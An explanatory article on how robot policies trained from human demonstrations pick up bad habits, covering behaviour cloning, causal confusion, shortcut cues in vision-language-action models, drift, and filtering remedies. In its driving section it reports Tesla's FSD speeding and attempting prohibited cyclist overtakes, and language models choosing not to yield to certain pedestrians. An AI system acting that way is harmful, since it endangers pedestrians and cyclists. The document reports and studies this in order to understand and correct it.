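# How robots pick up bad habits from teaching, and how teaching corrects them

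## How robots are taught and what counts as a bad habit

Many robots that handle objects learn their tasks from people instead of following hand-written motion programs. A person steers the robot through the task, takes over when it errs, or marks its attempts as good or bad, and a training procedure turns those records into behaviour. Some of that behaviour is unwanted. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to place a yellow cup inside a red one, using 100 ordinary recordings and 30 in which the approach and insertion were fine but the release was unstable. The trained arm could insert the cup correctly and then tip it over as the gripper let go. Two control models succeeded in 19 and 20 out of 20 trials when trained on the ordinary recordings only, but in 2 and 5 when trained on the mixture.

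The flawed recordings made up less than a quarter of the data, and each went wrong only briefly. That was still enough because of how the training procedure uses each recording.

### The teaching loop

A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In current systems it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A *demonstration* is a recording of a person performing the task, often by *teleoperation*, which means steering the robot remotely. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that each recording combines camera images and the robot's state at each moment with the actions that followed. Teleoperation data fit the robot's body closely because they come from that body. But the controls are clumsy and operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, and Potter's understanding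 is that only a fraction of the data ends up being useful.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. The procedure feeds the network one recorded moment, compares the predicted action with the one the operator took, and shifts the weights to shrink the difference. Write $D$ for the collection of recorded pairs of observation $o$ and action $a$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$. Training then looks for the weights that minimise

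$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart two actions are. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the cup stayed upright. A careless release counts as a right answer, on the same footing as a careful one.

Much recent work uses *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot actions. Developers typically start from a model already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on robot demonstrations, as *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes. A VLA usually predicts an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions $(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})$, all at once. In the cup trials, one of the two models, a VLA called π0.5, carried out 50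 actions per prediction at 30 actions a second. Each prediction therefore covered about 1.7 seconds of movement based on a single observation of the scene, which is long enough to include most of a bad release.

Teaching rarely stops at the first set of demonstrations. *PACER* (2026), a project on taking computer hardware apart, followed a typical loop. It began with *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained policy on a smaller set of data. The researchers fine-tuned a version of π0.5 on 710 teleoperated demonstrations of removing processors, graphics cards, fans, memory and connectors, then let the robot make 350 attempts alone. When an attempt ended in a failure or near miss that met their criteria, an operator immediately steered the robot onward from the state it had reached, and the recording became a correction for the robot to learn from. A *recovery* is movement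 that brings a robot back from an error to a state from which it can continue the task. In other projects, the supervisor takes control during the attempt, which is called an *intervention*.

People can also teach through *evaluative feedback*, which means judging behaviour as good or bad without indicating what to do instead. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots sharing one policy. After an initial stage with demonstrations and interventions, the operators only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The training system imitated actions from the successes and used the failures to select which successes to practise more. The success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Because a failure label doesn't include where the attempt went wrong, the system treated up to three seconds of images from shortly before the end as the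 likely trouble spot.

*Reinforcement learning* trains by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward added up over time. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, write the quantity to maximise as

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, when it is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here the outcome does enter the training, though only as far as the reward registers it. A reward that stopped counting once the yellow cup was inside the red one would leave the tipping untouched.

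### Two senses of "habit"

For a robot, a *bad habit* is an unwanted behaviour that it repeats in similar situations after training. A robot that tips the cup over in most releases has a bad habit, whereas a single tipped cup is an error. Zhang and colleagues use a narrower definition, a "repeatable action-chunk deviation within an otherwise task-consistent trajectory". This excludes a robot that gets everything wrong, because such a robot has not learned the task.

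Calling a habit unwanted also requires saying who doesn't want it. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, simulated a robot that several people correct in turn. One scripted user wants it to carry objects through the lower of two gaps in a wall, and another wants it to use the upper gap, so each has to undo what the other taught. A third kind of user wants the object set down just outside the goal area, and a robot that learns that preference fails the task by anyone's standard.

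In psychology, by contrast, a habit is a response that a situation triggers automatically, whatever the response currently achieves. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, trace habits to associations between stimulus and response that develop through repetition. Goal-directed action instead depends on knowing what an act brings about and wanting that result. The two can look identical. For example, a rat may press a lever to get food, or it may press automatically because the lever is there.

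The standard way to tell habits from goal-directed actions is *outcome devaluation*. Experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing while the animal is away from the lever. The most common method, according to the review *Place vs. Response Learning*, is to pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. The animal then gets the lever back, but pressing it delivers no food, because a reward would allow new learning during the test, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains. The pressing is goal-directed if the animal stops and a habit if it carries on. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a milder version. It gave mice 45 minutes with the flavoured drink they had been earning, or on another day with a different flavour, and compared how fast they pressed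 afterwards. Mice with limited training pressed less for a drink they had just had plenty of, which indicates that their pressing was goal-directed.

The test has worked badly with people. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment that found habits after three days of training but not after one, and three later studies that failed to reproduce the result. The paper's own experiment, with 107 students, replaced food with money so that the devalued outcome meant a financial loss. Longer training again made no difference, and most participants adjusted to the new value. Habit-like pressing was more common among people for whom the devaluation had not really worked, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. They were probably still pursuing something they thought was worth having. Some researchers have abandoned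 a clean division, and the meta-analysis *Bad habits–good goals?* places responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

People who teach robots can make the same mistake. A robot that tips cups can look stubborn to them, but it is behaving as it was trained to, because its reward doesn't penalize tipping.

The two senses do overlap. In both, a recognisable situation brings out a set response, and the response continues although its result is bad. A cloned policy would in fact fail the devaluation test every time. Its inputs are images, joint readings and perhaps an instruction. If the owner no longer wants the cups nested and nothing in those inputs changes, the output cannot change either. By the psychologist's standard, then, everything a cloned policy does is habit, the neat insertion as much as the clumsy release, and the test is useless for picking out the bad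 ones. (A robot that plans its actions from an explicit goal could pass, since a new goal would produce a new plan.)

Robot habits differ from those of animals and people in how they form and what can suppress them. An animal forms a habit by repeating its own rewarded acts, but the cup-placing arm learned its release from recordings of people's steering, before it had released a cup on its own. People can often suppress a habit if they have time, whereas a plain policy has no second system to override its learned response. In the experiments that Rafei and colleagues review, participants who had to answer almost at once gave their old, overtrained response, and those with longer to prepare mostly did not.

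Engineers identify a bad habit by comparing the robot's behavior either with ordinary demonstrations or with a policy trained without the faulty lessons. Pathak and Krishna could make the second comparison exactly because their users were scripted. They reran the whole training history without one user and counted, over 100 test attempts, how much more often the original robot did what that user preferred than the retrained robot did.

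### Three meanings of drift

Writers on robot faults use the word *drift* for three things that call for different remedies.

A robot can drift off course within a single performance. If it places its hand slightly off, it gets a view that was rare in the demonstrations, and its next action is worse. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such small errors accumulate until the robot's course departs from the expert's. This accumulation is called *compounding error*, and the gap between training situations and those the robot meets in action is called *distribution shift*. The robot's weights don't change during the performance, so returning it to its starting position removes the deviation but not the tendency to repeat it.

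Drift across rounds of training is a change in the policy itself. It is measured by giving the old and new versions the same images, joint readings and instruction and comparing the actions they predict. *RIFAR* (2026), a method for teaching robots a series of tasks, does this after 500 steps of new training. It gives most weight to the moments when the two versions disagree most, since averaging over a whole performance would dilute a local change. The paper also notes that drift is not the same as forgetting, because a changed action may be as good as the old one or better. Pathak and Krishna's robot drifts in this sense after every session, when it is trained on batches drawn half from the latest person's corrections and half from earlier corrections and the original demonstrations. Under this scheme, old lessons weaken but do not necessarily disappear. One habit that all the remaining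 users opposed shrank to 15% of its initial size and then stayed there, because the corrections that had taught it were still in the stored data. When the researchers deleted those corrections, it shrank to 2%.

The third possibility is that the policy stays fixed while the setting changes. Joints wear, someone knocks a camera, or a box is heavier than it looks. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) put a hidden load of 35 newtons on a simulated robot carrying a box of cream cheese. The policy planned the same motion as before, and the box fell short of the basket. They also cite a benchmark on which changes to physical conditions, table geometry and camera position together cut one policy's success rate from 91.8% to 44.2% and another's from 76.8% to 31.6%. Changes to appearance and layout alone lowered success by at most 6 percentage points. The setting can also change partway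 through a task. Across fourteen policies in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), between 20.8% and 56.1% of the runs that succeeded in an unchanging scene failed when the scene changed partway through.

A change in the robot's working conditions can easily be mistaken for a bad habit. A worn gripper pad, for example, can ruin a release in the same way every time. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining the policy to compensate may restore its success rate while hiding that the machine is failing. The obvious check is to run the same policy on a robot in good condition.

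If a robot's weights are frozen, its policy cannot pick up new bad habits merely from working. Given the same inputs, it will choose among the same actions with the same probabilities on its thousandth day as on its first, whatever mistakes it has made in between. A habit may appear late because the situation that triggers it had not come up before, but it was already there when training ended.

That is true of the policy but not always of the whole robot. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) describes systems that add planning, memory and tools around a frozen VLA. A memory that keeps routines from one job to the next could keep a bad one. It also isn't true of fleets like the 96 robots above, which receive retrained versions of their policy while they work.

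### Where bad habits come from

Bad habits have at least six sources. A policy can copy a fault from its teachers, as the cup-placing arm did. It can learn a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it, and so ignore the instruction whenever the scene looks familiar. Its own small errors can lead it into situations that its demonstrations never covered, where it may make the same useless movement each time. A person's praise can reward something the person didn't mean to praise. The order of the lessons also matters. When Pathak and Krishna replayed the same training sessions in a shuffled order, they got a measurably different robot. Correction can also teach the wrong thing. Some of their simulated users moved the robot's action only 30% of the way towards their own choice, so the action that went into the training data as the right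 answer was still 70% the robot's own, including whatever earlier users had taught it.

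## Faults copied from human teachers

Behaviour cloning does more than leave faults such as the cup-placing arm's bad releases uncorrected. For a policy that assigns a probability to each possible action, it minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, as *Physical AI* sets out:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\big].$$

The quantity $-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. A policy that gave bad releases of the cup zero probability would therefore have an infinite loss on the 30 recordings that show one, so training moves the robot away from being more careful than its teachers.

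The formula would be right if the recordings showed what the teachers intended. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) derives it by measuring how far the robot's policy is from an ideal teacher's, and the result contains only ideal actions, $a^*$. A person records $a = a^* + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an error caused by the hand, the joystick or a lapse of attention. Engineers put $a$ into a formula derived for $a^*$, so the robot learns the errors along with the intended actions.

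### Averaging and sampling

Suppose we describe a release only by the height of the yellow cup above its resting place when the gripper opens. The height is 0 cm in 100 demonstrations and 4 cm in the other 30, and the camera images just before the release look alike in all 130.

A policy that outputs a single height $x$ and trains on squared error minimises $100x^2 + 30(x-4)^2$. The minimum is at the average, $x = 120/130 \approx 0.9$ cm, a height from which no teacher let go. The robot succeeds every time if the cup can take a 1 cm drop, but fails every time if the cup can take only half a centimetre, even though 77% of its lessons were good. Training on absolute error instead minimises $100|x| + 30|x-4|$, which is lowest at 0 cm. This removes the fault because absolute error is minimised at the median, which stays at 0 cm when only 30 of the 130 lessons are bad.

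A policy that samples among its examples assigns the good release the probability $p$ that minimises $-100\log p - 30\log(1-p)$, which is $p = 100/130 \approx 0.77$. The robot then reproduces both releases in the same proportions as the teachers' examples, and drops the cup in 23% of its attempts.

Engineers often accept policies that can copy bad demonstrations because averaging demonstrations spoils good ones too. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, collected simulated demonstrations of an arm lifting a pot, 20 by the left handle and 20 by the right. The average of those grasps is somewhere between the handles. A sampling policy picks one handle or the other, but it can reproduce a bad method in the same way.

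By this arithmetic the arm in the real cup trials should have succeeded about 15 times in 20, and the two models managed 2 and 5. Part of the gap may come from things the example leaves out. The loss counts moments and not recordings, so a slow, fumbling release carries more weight than a crisp one. A policy may also draw a fresh action several times during a single release, and four draws that are each good 77% of the time are all good only 35% of the time. (π0.5, with its 1.7-second chunks, makes few such draws, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

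### How lay users go wrong

Researchers who study imperfect teaching have often made bad demonstrations artificially, by adding random actions to a good policy. In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) argue that people don't err like that. To find out how people do err, they built a dataset called Layman V1.0, which holds 1,200 demonstrations by 15 people with no background in robotics. The participants steered the robot with a phone app, partly by turning the phone. The simulated tasks were lifting a block, moving a can to its bin, and fitting a square nut over a peg. The tasks for a real arm were closing a drawer and moving a spoon from a holder to a coffee cup.

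Some users struggled with the controls but finished the job. One knocked the spoon holder out of place but still got the spoon into the cup. Others failed, either after struggling or after doing well until the last moment. For comparison, the researchers added deliberate errors, such as picking up the spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table.

To measure the harm, Sojib and Begum replaced a fifth of each set of expert demonstrations with faulty ones and trained the same kind of policy on every mixture. The table gives the success rates, with the last column showing the rates when they ran their automatic filter on the sets with failed demonstrations before training.

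| Task | Expert only | 20% clumsy but completed | 20% failed | 20% deliberately wrong | 20% failed, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift block | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% | 90% |
| Move can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% | 67% |
| Fit square nut | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% | 52% |
| Close drawer (real arm) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Move spoon (real arm) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 100% |

On the real arm, clumsy demonstrations that ended in success did about as much damage as failed ones. Sorting the recordings by whether the task was completed would have kept these clumsy successes. The figures are all multiples of a tenth, which suggests few trials, so they are rough.

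Inefficiency can sometimes help, though. Sojib and Begum point to an earlier dataset in which long, roundabout demonstrations made a policy more robust, mainly because the detours covered more of the situations the robot might meet.

Their filter, Behavior Cloning for Error Discovery (BED), needs nobody to label the recordings. It trains a policy and, at the same time, a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each demonstration $D_i$. In its simplest form it minimises

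$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(o,a)\in D_i}\big(\pi_\theta(o)-a\big)^2 \;+\; k\Big(mN-\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\Big)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $m$ is the share that the researchers expect to be good and $k$ sets how strictly the weights must add up to that share. If the shared policy predicts a demonstration's actions badly, that demonstration adds a lot to the first term, and the cheapest solution is to push its weight towards 0. The second term keeps all the weights from going to 0 together. A fuller version also penalises demonstrations whose path strays from the weighted average path. The researchers then round the weights and train the final policy on the demonstrations that scored 1.

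BED let through 1 of the 20 failed spoon demonstrations but 7 of the 20 failed attempts with the square nut. It did worst on deliberate errors with the can, passing 13 of 30. The expert who made those errors handled the arm smoothly but pursued a different goal, so the recordings looked much like good ones. The method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and resemble each other, while bad ones each go wrong differently. Both assumptions fail when most teachers share the same fault.

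Discarding a whole demonstration also wastes its good parts. The follow-up by Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues divides each demonstration into steps, such as picking up and placing, and drops only the steps that look unlike the same step in the good demonstrations. They tested it on a real arm that had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it. The arm succeeded in 15% of attempts when trained on 40 good and 20 flawed demonstrations, and in 15% when trained on the good ones alone. Keeping the sound steps of the flawed demonstrations raised this to 70%. BED, which removes whole demonstrations, reached 45% in the same test, which is odd because removing exactly the flawed ones gave only 15%. Luck in training probably accounts for some of these differences. Two of the researchers recorded the flawed demonstrations themselves, imitating lay users' mistakes, because collecting real ones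 on a physical arm posed safety risks.

### Inferring what the teacher meant

Filters keep an action or discard it. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, lets the training procedure revise it. Around each recorded action the method draws a region of radius $\Delta$ and treats everything inside as something the teacher might have meant:

$$C(o,a) = \{\,a' : \lVert a-a' \rVert \le \Delta\,\}.$$

The loss is lowest when the policy concentrates its probability on one action inside the region, no matter which. Because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, training favours actions that fit many neighbouring regions at once, which removes the jitter of individual recordings. Setting $\Delta = 0$ gives ordinary behaviour cloning, while a very large $\Delta$ lets any consistent behaviour minimise the loss, even one unrelated to the task. Sagheb and Losey recommend values between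 0.2 and 0.5 for actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, with larger values for worse teachers.

In a test of Counter-BC, 20 people each steered a robot arm through two minutes of air hockey, sometimes missing the puck. Over 50 rounds of training and testing, robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than robots trained with ordinary behaviour cloning or with two methods meant for imperfect teachers. In simulation, the advantage disappeared when the teacher made no errors, and too large a radius could make the results worse than those of ordinary behaviour cloning.

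Counter-BC would not fix the cup example. With a radius of 3 cm, every height between 1 and 3 cm is within range of both the good releases and the bad ones, so a robot that always dropped the cup from 2 cm would fully satisfy the loss. The method removes scatter around an intention that all the teachers share, but here almost a quarter of the recordings contain a distinct wrong movement.

In 2011, Daniel Grollman and Aude Billard taught a robot using only failed demonstrations. As Ackerman describes in *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, a person tried to show the robot how to prop up a block and how to toss a ball into a basket, and failed at both. The robot then tried different movements until one worked, using the failed examples to determine how widely to search. The recordings were useful because the algorithm treated them as failures. The method requires the robot to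 practise and someone or something to recognise success.

### Stop signs and other driving habits

The best-known stories of machines picking up people's faults are about cars. Showing that a policy copied a fault requires evidence that the fault is present in the training recordings and that a policy trained without those recordings lacks it. The cup trials and the Layman experiments meet both conditions, but none of the driving cases below does.

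Tesla's engineers programmed its cars to make rolling stops, though the behavior is often described as copied from human drivers, many of whom do the same. From 2020, the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla withdrew the feature through a recall in early 2022.

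By contrast, Tesla trained the system it showed in 2023 on human driving. The company said that only about 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop at stop signs, and that it had trained the system specially to stop. If the figure is right, a policy cloned from a representative sample of drivers would roll through about 199 of every 200 stop signs. A filter like BED would make this worse by treating the rare full stops as errors. To give full stops the same total weight as rolling ones, engineers would have to count each full stop 199 times. They would need to know the traffic law to do this, because the recordings alone don't show which kind of stop is correct. This is the closest that driving comes to an example of a copied habit, but the evidence is Tesla's own account of its data and training.

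Human-like driving can still be a design decision. In WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a pedestrian described a driverless taxi that accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front. He guessed that Waymo had made its cars more aggressive. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the company, confirmed that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive".

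In November 2026, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) listed overtaking cyclists, speeding and misreading signs among the system's faults. Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, had found the same faults in a test around Brussels, which *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) covered in September. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) gives the details. In 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, the car averaged 44 km/h. In 90% of them, it displayed the wrong limit. It also drove at 50 km/h moments after correctly identifying a 30 km/h sign. On six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids overtaking cyclists, it never displayed the right limit, and the supervising driver had to break off several attempts to overtake.

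The car's behavior resembles an impatient motorist's, but the details suggest another cause. The Tesla displayed the wrong speed limit in nearly every zone, whereas human drivers who speed often know the limit and ignore it. Overtaking a cyclist is lawful on many roads, so the car may have applied ordinary driving to a kind of street that its training covered poorly, which would be distribution shift. Landymore reports that the car was otherwise fairly courteous to cyclists and often yielded to them. Nothing in the reported findings links the faults to recordings of human drivers.

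*AI Is Learning Bad Habits From Human Drivers* (AutoSpies, September 2026) makes a more direct claim. This short item passes on an article from the car site CarBuzz and discusses drivers who brake for some types of pedestrian and not for others. Its subject and date suggest that the source is a King's College London study by Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026).

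In that study, which involved no cars, Yoldas and colleagues took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross and added a personal characteristic of the pedestrian. They then asked general-purpose language models whether the vehicle should stop. One model, Qwen-3, chose to stop in 92% of scenes when the pedestrian's gender was left out, 61% when the pedestrian was female, and 10% when the pedestrian was described as paralysed.

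Yoldas and colleagues also gave photographs to models that process images, and compared each model's decisions with its guesses about who was in the picture. In scenes where Qwen-2.5-VL had judged a stop necessary, it chose to stop for only 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned. This resembles a US finding that Black pedestrians wait 32% longer than white ones for drivers to yield. But another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of the people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white, which is hard to explain as a copy of the same drivers' behaviour. Yoldas and colleagues did not investigate the causes. The models they tested were general-purpose, not cloned from driving records, so any bias they inherited may have come from what people write and photograph rather than from how people drive.

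## Relying on the wrong cues

Flawless demonstrations can still teach a robot a bad habit. If two cues in the recordings predict the teacher's action equally well, the behaviour-cloning loss does not favour the one the teacher was responding to.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the classic example. Suppose engineers train two networks on the same recordings of a careful driver. Network A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks match the recordings closely, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps out in front of A, the light is off, so the car doesn't brake, and because it doesn't brake, the light stays off.

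This failure is known as *causal confusion*: a cloned policy goes wrong because it has mistaken something else for the cause of the expert's actions. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the mistake in the notation of causal inference, where $do(x)$ means that someone sets $x$ from outside instead of merely observing it:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on}) \approx 1, \qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}).$$

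In the recordings, the driver is almost certainly braking when the bulb is lit. But if a mechanic wired the bulb to a switch and turned it on, the driver would brake no more often than usual. Cloning estimates how likely braking is when the bulb is lit in the recordings, but safe driving depends on how likely braking is when the bulb is turned on independently.

The two networks are a thought experiment. For their tests, de Haan and colleagues used two simple control tasks and three Atari games, and gave some policies their own previous action as an extra input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted unseen expert moves better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played.

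Testing a policy on unseen recordings can't reveal this problem, because an expert is in control in those recordings too and the misleading cue still works. The cue stops working when the policy acts for itself, which is a case of distribution shift. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier study of driving in a video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

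### The car that never starts

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this problem in a driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian and obeyed the traffic rules, so the policy had no bad driving to copy. But a car at a red light stands still for many recorded moments and pulls away in only a few. The policy learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and once it had stopped, it often failed to start again.

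Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. They counted a trial as an example if the car stood still for at least eight seconds without any sign of accelerating and then ran out of time. These failures became more common as they increased the training data from 2 hours of driving towards 100, and most of their best results came from only 10 hours. They explain this by saying that extra hours mostly repeat the most common situations.

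*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) explains why training leads to such a useless policy. Suppose a recording contains 300 moments, with the driver braking at a red light for the first 200 and accelerating for the rest. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the moment the light changes, so it is right 99.7% of the time. On the road, however, it would keep repeating its own braking and never move.

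Leaving the previous action out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, because a network can infer it from two successive images. Wen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated movement tasks. In all six, the policy's actions were easier to predict from the previous nine actions than the expert's were. Some policies for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running figure, never started to run. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as three names for one problem.

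### Early remedies

De Haan and colleagues looked for the true cause by experiment. They described each observation by $n$ separate features and trained one network to act with any subset of them hidden:

$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi(x \odot G,\; G),$$

where $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros and $x \odot G$ sets the hidden features to zero. This gives $2^n$ policies, each with a different assumption about what matters. To choose among them, the researchers ran the policies, picked out the situations where they disagreed most, and asked the expert what to do there. In the driving example, a policy that relies on the light and one that relies on the pedestrian disagree when someone is in the road and the light is off, and one answer from the expert settles the matter. If no expert is available, the method instead tries out different policies and compares their total rewards.

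The 30 features used for Pong allow over a billion policies, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the method's complexity grows exponentially. De Haan and colleagues kept the search manageable by assuming that each feature contributes independently and estimating the contributions by linear regression. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. But asking the expert questions didn't help in the Atari games. The method also needs features that separate causes from irrelevant details, which raw camera images don't provide.

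Other researchers targeted the suspect cue directly. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system trained with the car's past positions hidden in half of the examples. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to predict the car's speed from the image so that it would rely less on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still failed to restart. All these methods require engineers to know which cue to distrust. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where human demonstrators look to teach the policy which parts of the image matter.

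### When the scene gives the task away

In VLAs, the neglected input is often the instruction. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, typically assigns one task to each arrangement of objects on a table, so a model that recognises the arrangement can succeed without using the instruction.

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, express this as the conditional mutual information $I(d;e\mid s)$, where $d$ is the decision the robot has to make, $s$ is the shortcut and $e$ is the proper evidence. It measures how much $e$ adds to what $s$ already reveals about $d$. If the arrangement always determines the task, the instruction adds nothing and $I(d;e\mid s)=0$. More demonstrations with the same pairing leave it at zero.

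*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested this by keeping the arrangement and changing the task. The study added 59 new tasks to 40 original LIBERO tasks, using the same starting scenes, with 20 attempts at each task. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones. Its success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object to pick up, 31.7% when the task was to open a drawer, and 11.0% when the instruction referred to another object of the same kind by its position. It failed all 260 attempts when the instruction changed where to put the object, such as on the stove instead of the plate. Hou and Zhao also cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which models made identical movements even when the instruction was meaningless text.

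When a model fails at a task, it may have ignored the instruction or it may have lacked the necessary movement. To distinguish these, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of them, including the small model SmolVLA, went to where the scene's original task began, as if the instruction hadn't changed. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. The instruction did affect these models, but mainly by triggering a location learned in training.

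Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction influences π0.5's actions. It does so both directly and through the parts of the network that process the image. When the requested object was moved but the instruction stayed the same, the robot reached for the object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So π0.5 can often locate the object, but the remembered location overrides the information from the image. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in unchanged scenes (199 reaches in 200 attempts), so ordinary tests don't expose the conflict.

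The same measurements led to a correction that needs no retraining. While π0.5 generates a movement, the method estimates each route's contribution, amplifies the contribution of the route through the image and subtracts that of the direct route. On one set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction didn't help with the barbecue sauce, which the model already had trouble matching to its name.

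### Opposing cues

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested VLAs on instructions and scenes that combined familiar parts in new ways. In one simulated task, the robot had to grasp one of two objects, identified by position or colour. The models had seen all the objects and locations in training, but the test paired the instructions with different arrangements. The table shows how often each VLA grasped the right object. Random choice would give 50%.

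| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

If a model always grasped something but ignored the instruction, its scores for "red" and "blue" would add up to about 100%, because it would choose the same way for both. GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on each, so the words did affect its choice, but it nearly always chose the wrong object. According to the paper, it had linked "red" to a downward movement, and in the test the red object was on top. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction.

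π0.5 often stalled. The researchers' hypothesis is that the word called for a downward movement and the image for an upward one, so that the two cancelled out and left the arm almost motionless until random noise tipped it one way. This would resemble the averaging of good and bad releases in the cup example. But π0.5 samples its movements, and a sampling policy should be able to settle on up or down, so the explanation needs a direct test.

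Another task from the same paper is more like the brake light example. In training, two burgers were always on the table, and the robot always packed one of them before the fries. When an attempt began with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight to the fries. They had learned to treat a single burger on the table, which was a result of the first step, as the signal for the second. The models also had trouble with new sequences. After learning to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink, they succeeded in at most 15% of attempts when asked for fries and then a drink. Most failures happened because they reached for the burger first.

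### Changing the training data

PerturBot, a method from Liu and colleagues, targets three shortcuts in π0.5. An object close to the camera on the robot's wrist can draw the arm away from the requested object. A familiar noun can trigger the action it accompanied in training, so a robot told to push a bowl picks it up. The robot may also lift its gripper after closing it on nothing, because a lift follows every successful grasp in the demonstrations.

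The method changes the training data in three ways. First, it edits distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, so the recorded action is still correct. Second, it splits each recording into short steps and has a vision-language model describe them in detail, including which hand moves, what it does, and the object's colour and position. Third, it cuts recordings of random movements and failed attempts into segments and labels each with what the robot actually did. For example, a failed attempt to pick up a bowl might contain a good example of moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

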